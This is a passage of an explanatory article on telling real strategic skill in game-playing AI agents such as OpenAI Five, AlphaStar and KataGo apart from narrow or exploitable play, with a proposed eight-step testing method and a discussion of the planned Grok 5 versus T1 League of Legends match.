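| Honor of Kings agent | Drafting, practice with 40 heroes | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |
| KataGo | Strong general play, deep search | The exploiter captured a ring of stones | Yes, in most games | Beat the old exploiter, lost to new ones |

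A strategy that reliably beats an agent is poor evidence that the agent is narrow. KataGo lost most of its games against its exploiter, yet it plays ordinary Go better than any human. ZZZKBot also lost regularly to some opponents, but it was narrow because it could only rush. To tell such agents apart, critics check whether an agent still wins at human speed, from behind, with unfamiliar heroes or rules, and against an opponent who has studied it. They also check whether it changes its plan when the plan fails.

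### Human speed and fair matches

Critics worry about speed mainly because it can hide other weaknesses. Game-AI researcher Mike Cook warned in 2018 that good team fighting could make OpenAI's Dota 2 bots look more competent overall than they were.

Winning at human speed rules out superhuman speed as the explanation for an agent's success, but it doesn't show that the agent has more than one plan. The Capture the Flag agents do best on this test, since they beat strong players most of the time even with a delay that made them about as slow as humans. Tencent's Honor of Kings agent gave commands at about the same rate as top players. AlphaStar won less often after DeepMind tightened its limits, although the opponents and maps changed too. ZZZKBot also passes, even though it relies on a handful of rushes and uses almost no unit control.

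According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts*, Cook also suggested that people might want to "re-examine the entire idea of humans playing against computers". Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, did this by separating seven kinds of fairness:

| Kind of fairness | What it compares | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What each side can see | OpenAI Five received every visible unit's exact health, while a human has to click on each unit |
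| Output | How fast and precisely each side can act | AlphaStar commanded units directly, without a mouse |
| Experience | How much each side has played | Each AlphaStar agent had about 200 years of practice |
| Knowledge | Information that others have compiled | Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a database of openings |
| Compute | How much each side can calculate | KataGo can examine millions of positions before a move |
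| Psychology | Effects of fear, stress and tiredness | Only the human players got nervous |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | A human guesses that coins are good and fire is bad |

Contests between humans usually regulate only input and output, for instance with weight classes, and everything else counts as skill. Canaan and colleagues point out that people praise a human for calculating further ahead or handling stress better, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

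Some critics conclude that no match can be completely fair unless the machine is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. If organisers try to even things out by letting the human use the machine's search program, and take this far enough, the same program ends up choosing the moves for both sides. If they instead ban every technique that amounts to mere calculation, no program could show mastery, because anything a program does can be described as following instructions.

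Canaan and colleagues use this argument against inferring human-level intelligence from a win, and it works well for that purpose. But a critic who asks only whether AlphaStar's plans work at human speed needs to change only AlphaStar's speed, not make the match completely fair. A commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an article by the research group AI Impacts, made the same distinction, writing that the purpose of an action limit is to remove a confounding factor, not to make the match fair.

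Canaan and colleagues don't dismiss unfair results. They observe that once an agent reaches a milestone, researchers usually try to repeat it with slower reactions, less training or less human expertise.

### Falling behind and changing plans

An agent that relies on snowballing should rarely win after losing its lead. OpenAI Five did so in its first game against OG.

But comebacks are rare even for good teams. In the toy model of snowballing, the much stronger all-round team usually lost when it started two fights behind. A critic therefore has to compare an agent with equally strong humans in the same position. This test would also miss KataGo's weakness, because KataGo lost its rings while apparently far ahead.

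The 2019 forum post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* makes the fullest case that an agent couldn't change plans. It argues that the ladder version of AlphaStar had a few solid openings for each race and superb unit control, but seldom reacted to what its opponent was doing.

The post attributes the problem to how the league learns. A human can anticipate how an opponent might answer a plan and choose a different one. In the league, training favours a better plan only after an agent with a bad plan loses to an agent that has found the answer to it. The league therefore learns answers only to strategies that some agent has tried, and trying as many as humans do would take an enormous amount of computing power. The writer thought this was why AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. The Protoss and Terran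 agents then had little practice against patient Zerg players and did worse against them on the ladder.

This explanation fits AlphaStar's loss to an unusual cannon rush and OpenAI Five's trouble with split-pushing. But changing plans isn't enough to show strategic skill. ZZZKBot followed a rule to switch to a different rush after a loss, without understanding why the last one had failed. A more useful sign of skill is a new plan that responds to what the opponent is doing.

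### Unfamiliar heroes and rules

The strictest version of this test requires an agent to cope with something new without further training. The Capture the Flag agents did this on new maps. Wei and colleagues' one-on-one agent never won against either of two heroes it hadn't trained on. OpenAI Five and Tencent's agent never faced unfamiliar heroes, because their match rules excluded them.

AlphaStar won its first ten games on a single map. The Escapist objected that maps affect which strategies work. Small maps favour short, aggressive games, while long, indirect routes between the bases encourage flying units. A professional has techniques for many kinds of map, but most of them are wasted if every game is played on the map the agent trained on.

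Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from self-play. According to Canaan and colleagues, he pointed out that it couldn't handle variations of the game without more training. The best human Go player could also play on a different-sized board or lose on purpose, and spectators tend to assume that a program could too.

Humans also need practice when a game changes. OpenAI switched to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the OG match. Berner and colleagues say they could do this because they had developed tools, which they called "surgery", for transferring a trained network to a changed game and training it further. They used these tools more than twenty times in ten months.

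OpenAI Five needed far more practice than a human would. According to PC Gamer, in August 2018 it was playing 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. At that rate, it would play 1,440 years' worth in eight days, while a human could play perhaps 100 hours in that time.

### Chollet on skill and learning

AI researcher François Chollet thinks this difference in practice matters more than the result of a match. He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it gains skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes his formal definition of intelligence, which accounts for the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalise to them, and the system's experience and built-in knowledge.

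Developers can make a system as skilled as they like if they can give it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, so high skill reached this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle benchmarks based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, still makes this argument.

Chollet wrote that any problem becomes one of pattern recognition if the training data cover it densely enough, and that intelligence is needed only where the data are sparse. He therefore thought we would learn nothing from whether an agent beat top players at StarCraft or Dota 2. A win would mean only that the agent had trained on enough data, and its developers could turn a loss into a win by making some improvements and training it on ten times as many games.

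OpenAI Five beat the world champions after much more training than it had when it lost at The International. AlphaStar also needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human Ingenuity Beats AI's Machine Precision*, a critical essay, estimates that each agent's 200 years of training came to just over ten million games, all to learn to play one race against the same race on one map.

KataGo fits less well, because training on many ring positions did not stop new exploiters from beating it. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning efficiency still describes the failure well, since KataGo has far more skill than a novice but learned this defence much less efficiently.

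His definition also has critics. *On a measure of intelligence* says that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but probably doesn't cover everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that benchmarks built around one type of abstract puzzle may measure only skill at those puzzles.

Chollet's argument is hard to apply to games mainly because he was defining intelligence, while the dispute over OpenAI Five is about strategic skill. A chess master who took thirty years to learn the game is still a master. Similarly, an agent could in principle fully master Dota 2 strategy through thousands of years of practice, so slow learning doesn't prove that its play is narrow. But it does give opponents a reason to look for weaknesses in situations the agent has rarely practiced.

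### Opponents who have studied the agent

Just before Arena opened, Irpan wrote that he fully expected someone to find a cheese strategy that OpenAI Five had trouble handling. Players had found several against the one-on-one bot, and this time many more people would try. Professional teams also had little to lose, because beating the agent consistently would be good publicity and they could keep quiet about failing.

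He thought the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. He allowed that the agent might be too good, like a version of AlphaGo that won all 60 of its games against professionals, but Arena would be a much larger test.

Irpan was partly right, since one team found a way to beat the agent repeatedly by split-pushing. But split-pushing is a standard tactic, not cheese, and skill seems to have mattered more than he expected, because most of the winning players held the game's highest rank.

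After losing to the agent, OG's captain, N0tail, said in an interview that OG would certainly win at least one of five more games, and that over 50 games they would start winning "very very reliably". He had also expected to win the first match, so his confidence is weak evidence by itself. The Capture the Flag testers' experience gives his prediction some support. They learned to beat their agents on a fixed map in only six hours, whereas 50 games of Dota 2 at 45 minutes each would take about 38 hours.

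Professional players normally study their opponents, and Kasparov complained in 1997 that he hadn't been able to study Deep Blue. He argued that IBM should have released the program's earlier games before the match. Canaan and colleagues note that IBM's team had prepared openings specifically for Kasparov, although none of them was played. TLO had a similar problem against AlphaStar, because he thought he was facing one agent when he was facing five.

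### What defenders answer

The simplest defence of a narrow tactic is that the aim of a game is to win, and Dota 2 doesn't reward variety. In the discussion of AI Impacts' article, a former semi-professional StarCraft player who counted AlphaStar's fast decisions as skill took this further. He argued that if AlphaStar didn't need long-term planning to beat professionals, he wouldn't need it to beat a beginner either.

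This is a good reply to anyone who treats a one-sided win as proof that the winner can't plan, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar could plan. A strong human has also played opponents of equal strength, and those games give better evidence of planning. When AlphaStar got into trouble in the live match against MaNa, it needed one unit that could shoot down his flying transport. Another commenter pointed out that it chased the transport with three Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units.

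Defenders can also say that good human players use the same plans. MMOBomb's *AI Teams Can Beat Humans At Dota 2, Impressing Bill Gates* quotes OpenAI listing the "5-hero push" among the high-level strategies its agent had learned. Professional Dota 2 teams group up to take towers, and StarCraft professionals sometimes rush, so neither plan shows a lack of skill. Critics have a stronger case when they ask what the agent does after a push fails, since a good human team usually has another plan.

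A plan that looks crude or strange may also be correct. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s that learned by self-play, played certain opening rolls differently from experts. Computer simulations later confirmed that its choice was better, and it became standard. OpenAI said that dozens of professionals had practised against its one-on-one Dota 2 bot and that everyone had adapted to its fast style, according to Inquirer's *‘Dota 2’ AI makes strides against world’s best players*.

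Other cases are less clear. Irpan thought OpenAI Five's early buybacks (paying to revive dead heroes) might have value, but he couldn't tell whether they made sense or the bot was just playing oddly. AlphaStar built more workers than professionals do, apparently as insurance against harassment. Almost two years later, a StarCraft fan reported that no professional had copied this in about 1,000 games in a leading Korean league, and that most considered it a mistake.

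Whether humans copy an agent's strange plan is only a rough test of how good the plan is. They may reject a good plan because they can't carry it out, or because it depends on the agent's other habits. For example, an early buyback is more valuable to a team that wins most of its fights. The backgammon case is more convincing because simulations tested the move itself.

Defenders also complain that critics demand more after every result. The former StarCraft player said he could keep finding objections indefinitely. He could object to AlphaStar's perfect precision if its speed were fair, or object that human eyes can't take in the whole screen at once if it had to use a virtual mouse. Similarly, many people treated chess as a measure of intelligence until Deep Blue won and commentators called its method brute force.

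It is sometimes reasonable for critics to ask for a harder test after an agent wins. If people expect a game to require long-term planning and an agent wins without it, they have learned that the game was a poor test of planning. But critics are more persuasive when they state their expectations in advance. In the 2017 post *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan expected that reinforcement learning could handle the unit control that decides one-on-one games, but that the longer-term planning in a full match would be hard. After the OG match, he accepted that the win was no fluke and thought the agent could beat even stronger teams with enough training. He also wrote that people still take pride in learning from very few examples, and that an agent that could do this well would leave critics with few excuses.

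### Facts and the meaning of understanding

More games could settle much of the dispute, such as how often a prepared team beats an agent or what the agent does against a new hero. One commenter on AI Impacts' article was about 75% confident that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not beat top Dota 2 players in single draft, a mode that offers each player only a few random heroes. He expected this to hold even with 100 times the computing power of projects at the time, unless there was a breakthrough as important as deep learning. Tencent's agent, which plays 40 heroes in Honor of Kings, is slight evidence against his prediction, although that game is simpler than Dota 2.

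No match could settle some of the other claims. The forum post on AlphaStar argues that known reinforcement learning methods can't produce genuine causal reasoning, and could at most produce an agent that plays as if it had reasoned. But two agents that choose the same action in every possible situation get the same results. Whether only one of them understands the game then depends on whether understanding means being able to play well or reaching decisions in a particular way.

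Human experts don't reason through every move either. The former StarCraft player said that professionals think up new strategies between games and then practise until the right responses are instinctive. They can usually explain a manoeuvre afterwards, even if they had never put the reason into words before. OpenAI's Greg Brockman similarly told The Outline that the Dota 2 bots needed "a type of artificial instinct". If human instinct can contain strategic knowledge, acting on instinct isn't evidence that an agent lacks it.

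Whether AlphaStar had strategic skill is partly a factual question, because it did not always play as a reasoning agent would. Terran players can wall off their base with supply depots, which they lower to let their own units through and raise to keep enemies out. In one game, AlphaStar left the wall incomplete and raised the depots only after the enemy had run inside. A player who knew what the wall was for would have closed the gap or raised the depots sooner. In another game, AlphaStar trapped its new units behind its factories. It could have lifted a factory out of the way, but it destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units could leave. Replays are good evidence of this kind of failure, in which a habit stops working when the situation changes slightly.

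Replays show what an agent does, but they are much weaker evidence of how it reaches its decisions. One StarCraft viewer concluded from replays that AlphaStar never scouted its opponent's buildings, then withdrew the claim after AlphaStar's developers presented examples of such scouting. The viewer still thought it scouted badly by professional standards. Gleave and colleagues' robot blocker looked helpless, but its posture made the runner fall.

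Researchers can get better evidence by looking inside the network. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) studied OpenAI Five's hidden state, the memory it carries from one action to the next. They trained separate small networks to predict from this memory which buildings each team would destroy. The predictions improved as OpenAI Five trained, and could be right 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

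In the second game against OG, these networks predicted an attack on a tower at the top of the map. After 27 seconds, the heroes had reached it, and the networks also predicted an attack on another tower in OG's base. When one of OG's heroes came to defend that tower, the networks stopped predicting that the attack would continue. This change in the prediction suggests that the agent was responding to the defence, and is better evidence of that than the heroes' movement alone.

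Being able to predict OpenAI Five's attacks from its memory still doesn't prove that it planned them as a human would. The same method could also predict which buildings the enemy would destroy, and OpenAI Five didn't plan those attacks. Its memory may therefore contain information that can be used to forecast an attack but doesn't cause it. A more direct test would be to change the part of the memory that predicts a target and check whether the heroes then attack a different one.

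## How to design a test that exposes narrow play

An agent's win rate or rating can hide a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly. A better way to test the agent is to look for opponents and conditions it can't handle, and report those results separately.

### What an average hides

Suppose agent A wins 99% of its games against ordinary teams but only 10% against teams that use one particular counter-strategy. Agent B wins 90% and 55%. Their overall win rates depend on how many opponents use the counter:

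| Share of opponents using the counter | A's win rate | B's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 86.5% |
| 16.7% | 84.2% | 84.2% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 72.5% |

A looks better than B as long as fewer than one in six opponents use the counter. But any team that learns the counter will beat A nine times in ten, while no team can reliably beat B, whether or not it knows the counter.

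If 0.5% of opponents used the counter, A would lose 14 or 15 of 1,000 games. About ten of those losses would come from the 995 games against ordinary teams, and four or five from the five games against the counter. The total alone doesn't show that A loses most of its games against the counter. A test against 100 randomly chosen opponents would probably miss the counter, since there is a 61% chance that none of them would use it.

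### Copies and cycles distort ratings

A player's Elo rating also depends on who else is in the field. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that fitting Elo ratings makes each player's predicted average result against that field equal its actual average.

In a field of one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player, everyone averages 50%. If two more players who always choose scissors join, and everyone plays everyone else once with a draw counting as half a win, rock averages 75%, paper 25% and each scissors player 50%, although none of the original players has changed how they play. Elo ratings fitted to these results put rock 316 points above paper and predict that rock will win 86% of their games, but rock loses all of them.

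Go programs show a milder version of this. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at the commercial program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network (which judges positions) and the other a policy network (which suggests moves). The three form a cycle, and Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings:

| Match | Actual win rate of the first-named program | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
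| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The last column comes from their extension of Elo, which gives each player two extra numbers, $a$ and $b$, as well as a rating $r$. The predicted chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ is

$$\hat p_{ij} = \sigma\left(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

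We can treat $a$ and $b$ as a player's coordinates on a flat map. If rock, scissors and paper sit at equal distances around a circle, the extra terms can favour rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock, even though all three have equal ratings. The extra terms improve the predictions, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that the ratings can still be manipulated by adding copies of agents.

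### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues address the problem of copies with Nash averaging. The method is based on a game in which two people each secretly choose an agent from the pool, and each wants theirs to beat the other's. It finds a mix of choices that neither person can improve on, or the most evenly spread one if there are several. An agent's score is its average result against that mix.

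In the five-player field above, the mix is one third rock, one third paper and one ninth each of the three scissors players. Everyone then scores 50%, as they did before the copies were added. Adding ten more scissors players would only split the same third into smaller parts, so organisers can include every agent they have without worrying about duplicates.

The method can also compare agents on a set of tasks. One person chooses an agent, and the other chooses the task on which it will do worst. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to Atari games in 2018, humans tied with the best agents.

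Nash averaging, applied to agents A and B with the two kinds of opponent as tasks, exposes the weakness but ignores the results of ordinary games. Both agents do worse against the counter, so the player choosing the task always picks it, and A scores 10% and B scores 55%. An agent that won only 60% of ordinary games but 56% against the counter would rank above B.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* makes the same criticism more generally. Nash averaging may rate agents on just a few tasks even when much more data is available, and it has no way to give important tasks more weight. Ignoring ordinary games makes sense if every opponent can learn the counter, but it makes much less sense if a professional team needs weeks of practice to learn it.

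The method is also difficult to extend beyond two players. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that some extensions to larger games lose the protection against copies. A match between two teams can still be treated as a two-player game if each team is rated as a whole.

No way of averaging results can reveal a counter that no opponent in the pool uses, so the test must include a search for one. The following plan does this in eight steps.

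### Steps 1 to 3: change the match

The developer should first limit the agent's speed and precision, because these limits have to apply during training and all later results depend on the trained agent. The limits should cover accuracy and short bursts of fast action as well as average speed, and should be based on measurements of humans in the same situations. This can mean retraining the agent, which takes more work than making a finished agent's aim worse, as was done in the Capture the Flag tests. An agent that plays well under these limits can still depend on one plan.

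Step 2 is to vary the heroes, maps and rules, and to keep some of them out of training so that the test can separate what the agent has practised from what it can work out. SMACv2 exposed memorised moves by randomising armies and starting positions.

Experts should choose some of the line-ups, because random selection is not enough when there are millions of possibilities. If one in 1,000 line-ups gives the agent serious trouble, a test with 300 random line-ups has a 74% chance of including none of them. One setting should also stay fixed for the later steps, because constant change makes it harder for opponents to study the agent, as the Capture the Flag testers found.

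Step 3 is to start some games with the agent ahead and others with it behind. Ordinary matches may rarely test how well an agent with a strong opening plays without a lead. In the toy model of snowballing, the opening specialist would win only one or two of 20 games when it starts two fights behind, while the all-round team would win about eight.

The starting positions can come from recorded human games, with each side's heroes, gold and buildings restored. The agent and a strong human team should each play the same positions against the same opponents. This requires many hours of human play and software that can start a game partway through. The test would also miss a weakness like KataGo's, which appears while the agent seems far ahead.

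### Step 4: add baselines and unfamiliar opponents

Scripted opponents are the easiest to build. A tester can write several early rushes, a team that avoids every fight, and a few deliberately odd plans, then run thousands of games overnight. The tester should also train a blind baseline, like the one for SMAC, to check that winning requires players to respond to their opponents.

Scripted opponents no longer surprise an agent once the developer has trained it against them, so the tester must keep some secret. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) shows how much difference this can make.

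In this benchmark, a match lasts 1,000 throws and the score is wins minus losses. The opponents are 43 programs from two competitions in the early 2000s. Some always make the same throw or follow a fixed sequence, while the best try to predict the opponent's next throw from the earlier ones. A player who throws at random breaks even with all of them, so an agent can only do better by exploiting patterns in their throws, which may make its own throws predictable.

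Lanctot and colleagues therefore report two numbers, the average score against the 43 programs and the size of the loss to the worst of them. Their combined score subtracts the loss from the average:

| Player | Average score | Loss to its worst opponent | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288.2 | 3.7 | 284.5 |
| PopRL, trained against the 43 programs and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
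| Biopic, a competition entry | 196.4 | 36.7 | 159.7 |
| Chinchilla, a language model predicting the next throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Phasenbott, a competition entry | 232.3 | 111.7 | 120.5 |
| Random throws | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Phasenbott has a higher average than Biopic, but it loses to its worst opponent by three times as much as Biopic does. Random play is very hard to exploit but wins nothing on average, so low exploitability alone doesn't show skill either. The combined score weights the average and exploitability equally, and the researchers note that other uses may call for different weights.

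The researchers also tested how well a learned agent played against unfamiliar programs. An agent trained against all 43 programs averaged about 220 points against them. Agents trained against 33 programs averaged only 120 to 130 points against the other ten, a drop of more than 40%. The researchers repeated this with 50 different choices of the ten, so a few unusual programs can't explain the drop. The agents had still learned something general, since they kept more than half of the score against new opponents.

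The random player's loss of 9.3 was due to chance, since its true exploitability is zero. If a tester takes the worst of many noisy results, some opponent will probably look dangerous by luck. For example, if an agent is evenly matched with each of 43 opponents and plays each one 20 times, there is a 92% chance that at least one opponent wins 14 or more games. The tester should therefore retest any apparent weakness in a new set of games before reporting it.

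Melting Pot, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, tests agents with unfamiliar opponents in more complicated games. Developers can train their agents in each game as much as they like, but some of the other players in the test are agents that theirs have not trained with. Many of the games reward cooperation, so the test also shows whether an agent can cooperate with unfamiliar players. These unfamiliar agents are trained too, so researchers don't have to write each one by hand.

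A set of test opponents reveals only the weaknesses its members happen to attack. Lanctot and colleagues checked this by training eight exploiters against each of the 43 programs and keeping the best exploiter's result for each. These exploiters beat the programs by 420 points on average, while the most damaging opponent already in the set beat them by 316, so the set had missed about a quarter of the damage the exploiters could do.

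### Step 5: pay experts to find a repeatable counter

Human experts can invent plans that nobody wrote into the test. They should play the same frozen version of the agent for several days, watch its replays and talk to each other. The tester should pay them for finding a reliable counter rather than for winning a single game, so they have a reason to try risky ideas.

An expert who thinks they have found a plan that reliably beats the agent would write it down and then play ten more games with it. If the agent normally wins 90% of its games against the expert's team, the team would win six or more by luck in only about one of every 7,000 ten-game sets, so six wins would be strong evidence that the plan works. Unlike Arena's results, this count excludes games in which the team was still learning.

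Checking each claimed counter takes ten 45-minute games, or seven and a half hours, and a team game needs at least five experts. Experts also tend to look for weaknesses that would make sense in a human. Professionals used KataGo for years, and as far as is known, none of them discovered the ring exploit.

If the agent can learn between games in normal use, the experts should also play a version that does. The developer can then report how many losses the agent needs before it can stop the experts' counter-strategy.

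### Steps 6 and 7: train exploiters, retrain the agent and attack again

An exploiter can play far more games than any group of experts. Timbers and colleagues train their exploiter with search and reinforcement learning, and they checked the method on small games where they could compute the exact best response. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) trains new exploiters from scratch against saved versions of an agent. In its experiments with a simple form of poker, exploitability under an older training method rose and fell during training. A tester therefore can't assume that a later version is safer, and should attack the version that will play.

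A failed search might only mean that the exploiter was poor. To check, the tester could plant a weakness in a copy of the agent, for example by stopping it from ever defending one tower, and see whether the exploiter finds it. If the exploiter misses it, its failure against the real agent is very weak evidence that the agent is strong.

A weakness is more serious if finding it takes little computation, so the tester should repeat the search with different amounts, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the computation used to train the agent. The exploiter also needs the same limits on speed and precision as the agent.

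Training an exploiter is probably the most demanding step in a five-player game, because the exploiter has to control a whole team and learn to coordinate it. It also works best with only two sides. Lanctot and colleagues note that games with more players have no clear definition of optimal play, and so no obvious standard for measuring how far an agent falls short.

In step 7, the developer trains the agent against everything found in the earlier steps, and the tester then trains new exploiters and invites the experts back. This second attack matters because an agent can learn to beat its original exploiter and still lose to new ones, as KataGo did. If a new exploiter needs ten times as much computation as the old one to reach the same win rate, retraining has helped, even though the agent can still lose.

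The agent should also replay its ordinary games to check whether it has become worse at them. Each round costs about as much as the first, and however many rounds the developer runs, the next exploiter might still succeed. The tester should therefore set the number of rounds beforehand rather than stop after the first one in which the exploiter fails.

### Step 8: publish results by opponent

Developers should publish every game in order, with the players, line-ups, starting position, result and replay, and mark games that one side abandoned. For exploiters, they should also give the amount of computation used. Readers can then work out an average for the opponents they care about and see whether a few teams account for most of the losses.

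Publishing the replays and detailed results takes little effort compared with running the games. The main drawback is that future opponents can learn every counter from the replays, so a developer may want to retrain the agent before releasing them. Even detailed results can't show how the agent would do against untested opponents.

They do show how much to conclude from a perfect record. If an agent loses a fraction $p$ of its games, the chance that it wins $n$ in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

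$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If games are independent and opponents are drawn at random, an agent that wins 300 games without a loss probably loses fewer than 1% of games against opponents like those it faced. If the 300 games were all against the same ten teams, they are much weaker evidence of how the agent would do against an eleventh.

Agent A has a 23% chance of winning 100 games in a row when 0.5% of opponents use the counter. If it did, the formula would give an upper bound of about 3% on its loss rate. That bound is correct for this mix of opponents, since A's overall loss rate is 1.4%, but A would still lose 90% of its games to a team that knew the counter.

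If 0.5% of teams use a counter, a tester needs about 600 randomly chosen opponents to have a 95% chance of facing it at least once. Asking a few experts to look for the counter usually takes less effort.

### The proposed match between Grok 5 and T1

Elon Musk proposed the League of Legends match on 25 November 2025. In a post quoted in VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, he asked whether Grok 5 could beat "the best human team" in 2026, without naming one. T1 answered "We are ready, R U?", according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok*.

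Musk's conditions cover most of step 1. With only a camera's view, Grok couldn't read exact health values or positions from the game's data, and its reaction time and click rate would be limited to human levels. International Business Times describes these limits as a professional's speed, while Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) describes them as average human ability. Neither report mentions a limit on accuracy, and a model that clicks no faster than a professional could still have a big advantage if it never missed.

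T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, also wanted a limit on the AI's speed. According to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*, he said on television that the match would be meaningless if an AI could dodge every attack instantly. He thought judgement and strategic movement should decide it. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, appeared with him and warned that without limits the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker.

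Musk also claimed that Grok 5 would be able to play any game just by reading the instructions and experimenting. If his company kept to this, the match would go further than step 2, because the whole game would be unfamiliar to the model. But League of Legends is a poor choice for testing the claim, because a large language model has probably already read many online guides to it. A newly designed game, or League of Legends with new heroes and changed rules, would be a better test.

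The published conditions cover none of the other steps: games that start from behind, scripted or unfamiliar opponents, practice against a frozen version, exploiters, retraining or publication of the replays. Sheep Esports reported that even the date and the opposing team were undecided when Musk made the announcement.

A win would still be impressive, particularly through a camera, but a short match is weak evidence of reliability. If Grok won five games out of five, its loss rate against the same team playing the same way could still be as high as 45% by the exact formula. Those five wins would be even weaker evidence of how T1 would do after studying the model for a week.

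The easiest improvement would be to give T1 a frozen copy of Grok for that week, then play 20 or more games over several days with the full choice of heroes. T1 could write down its plans before the match, and the organisers could publish every replay. This would cover much of steps 2, 5 and 8 without extra training.

The match does not appear to have taken place. On 10 November 2026, Musk still described Grok 5 as a future model and said it should overtake a rival within "2 or 3 months", according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). A match with the finished model would therefore be in 2027 rather than 2026.

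By then T1 will no longer be the reigning champions, because the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming beat them 3–1 in the semi-final of the 2026 World Championship (Championat, *«Я вернусь сильнее». Faker — о поражении от BLG и вылете T1*, 2026). Faker first explained the loss by saying that their opponents had prepared better. Nothing announced about the Grok match would let T1 prepare for the model in the same way.
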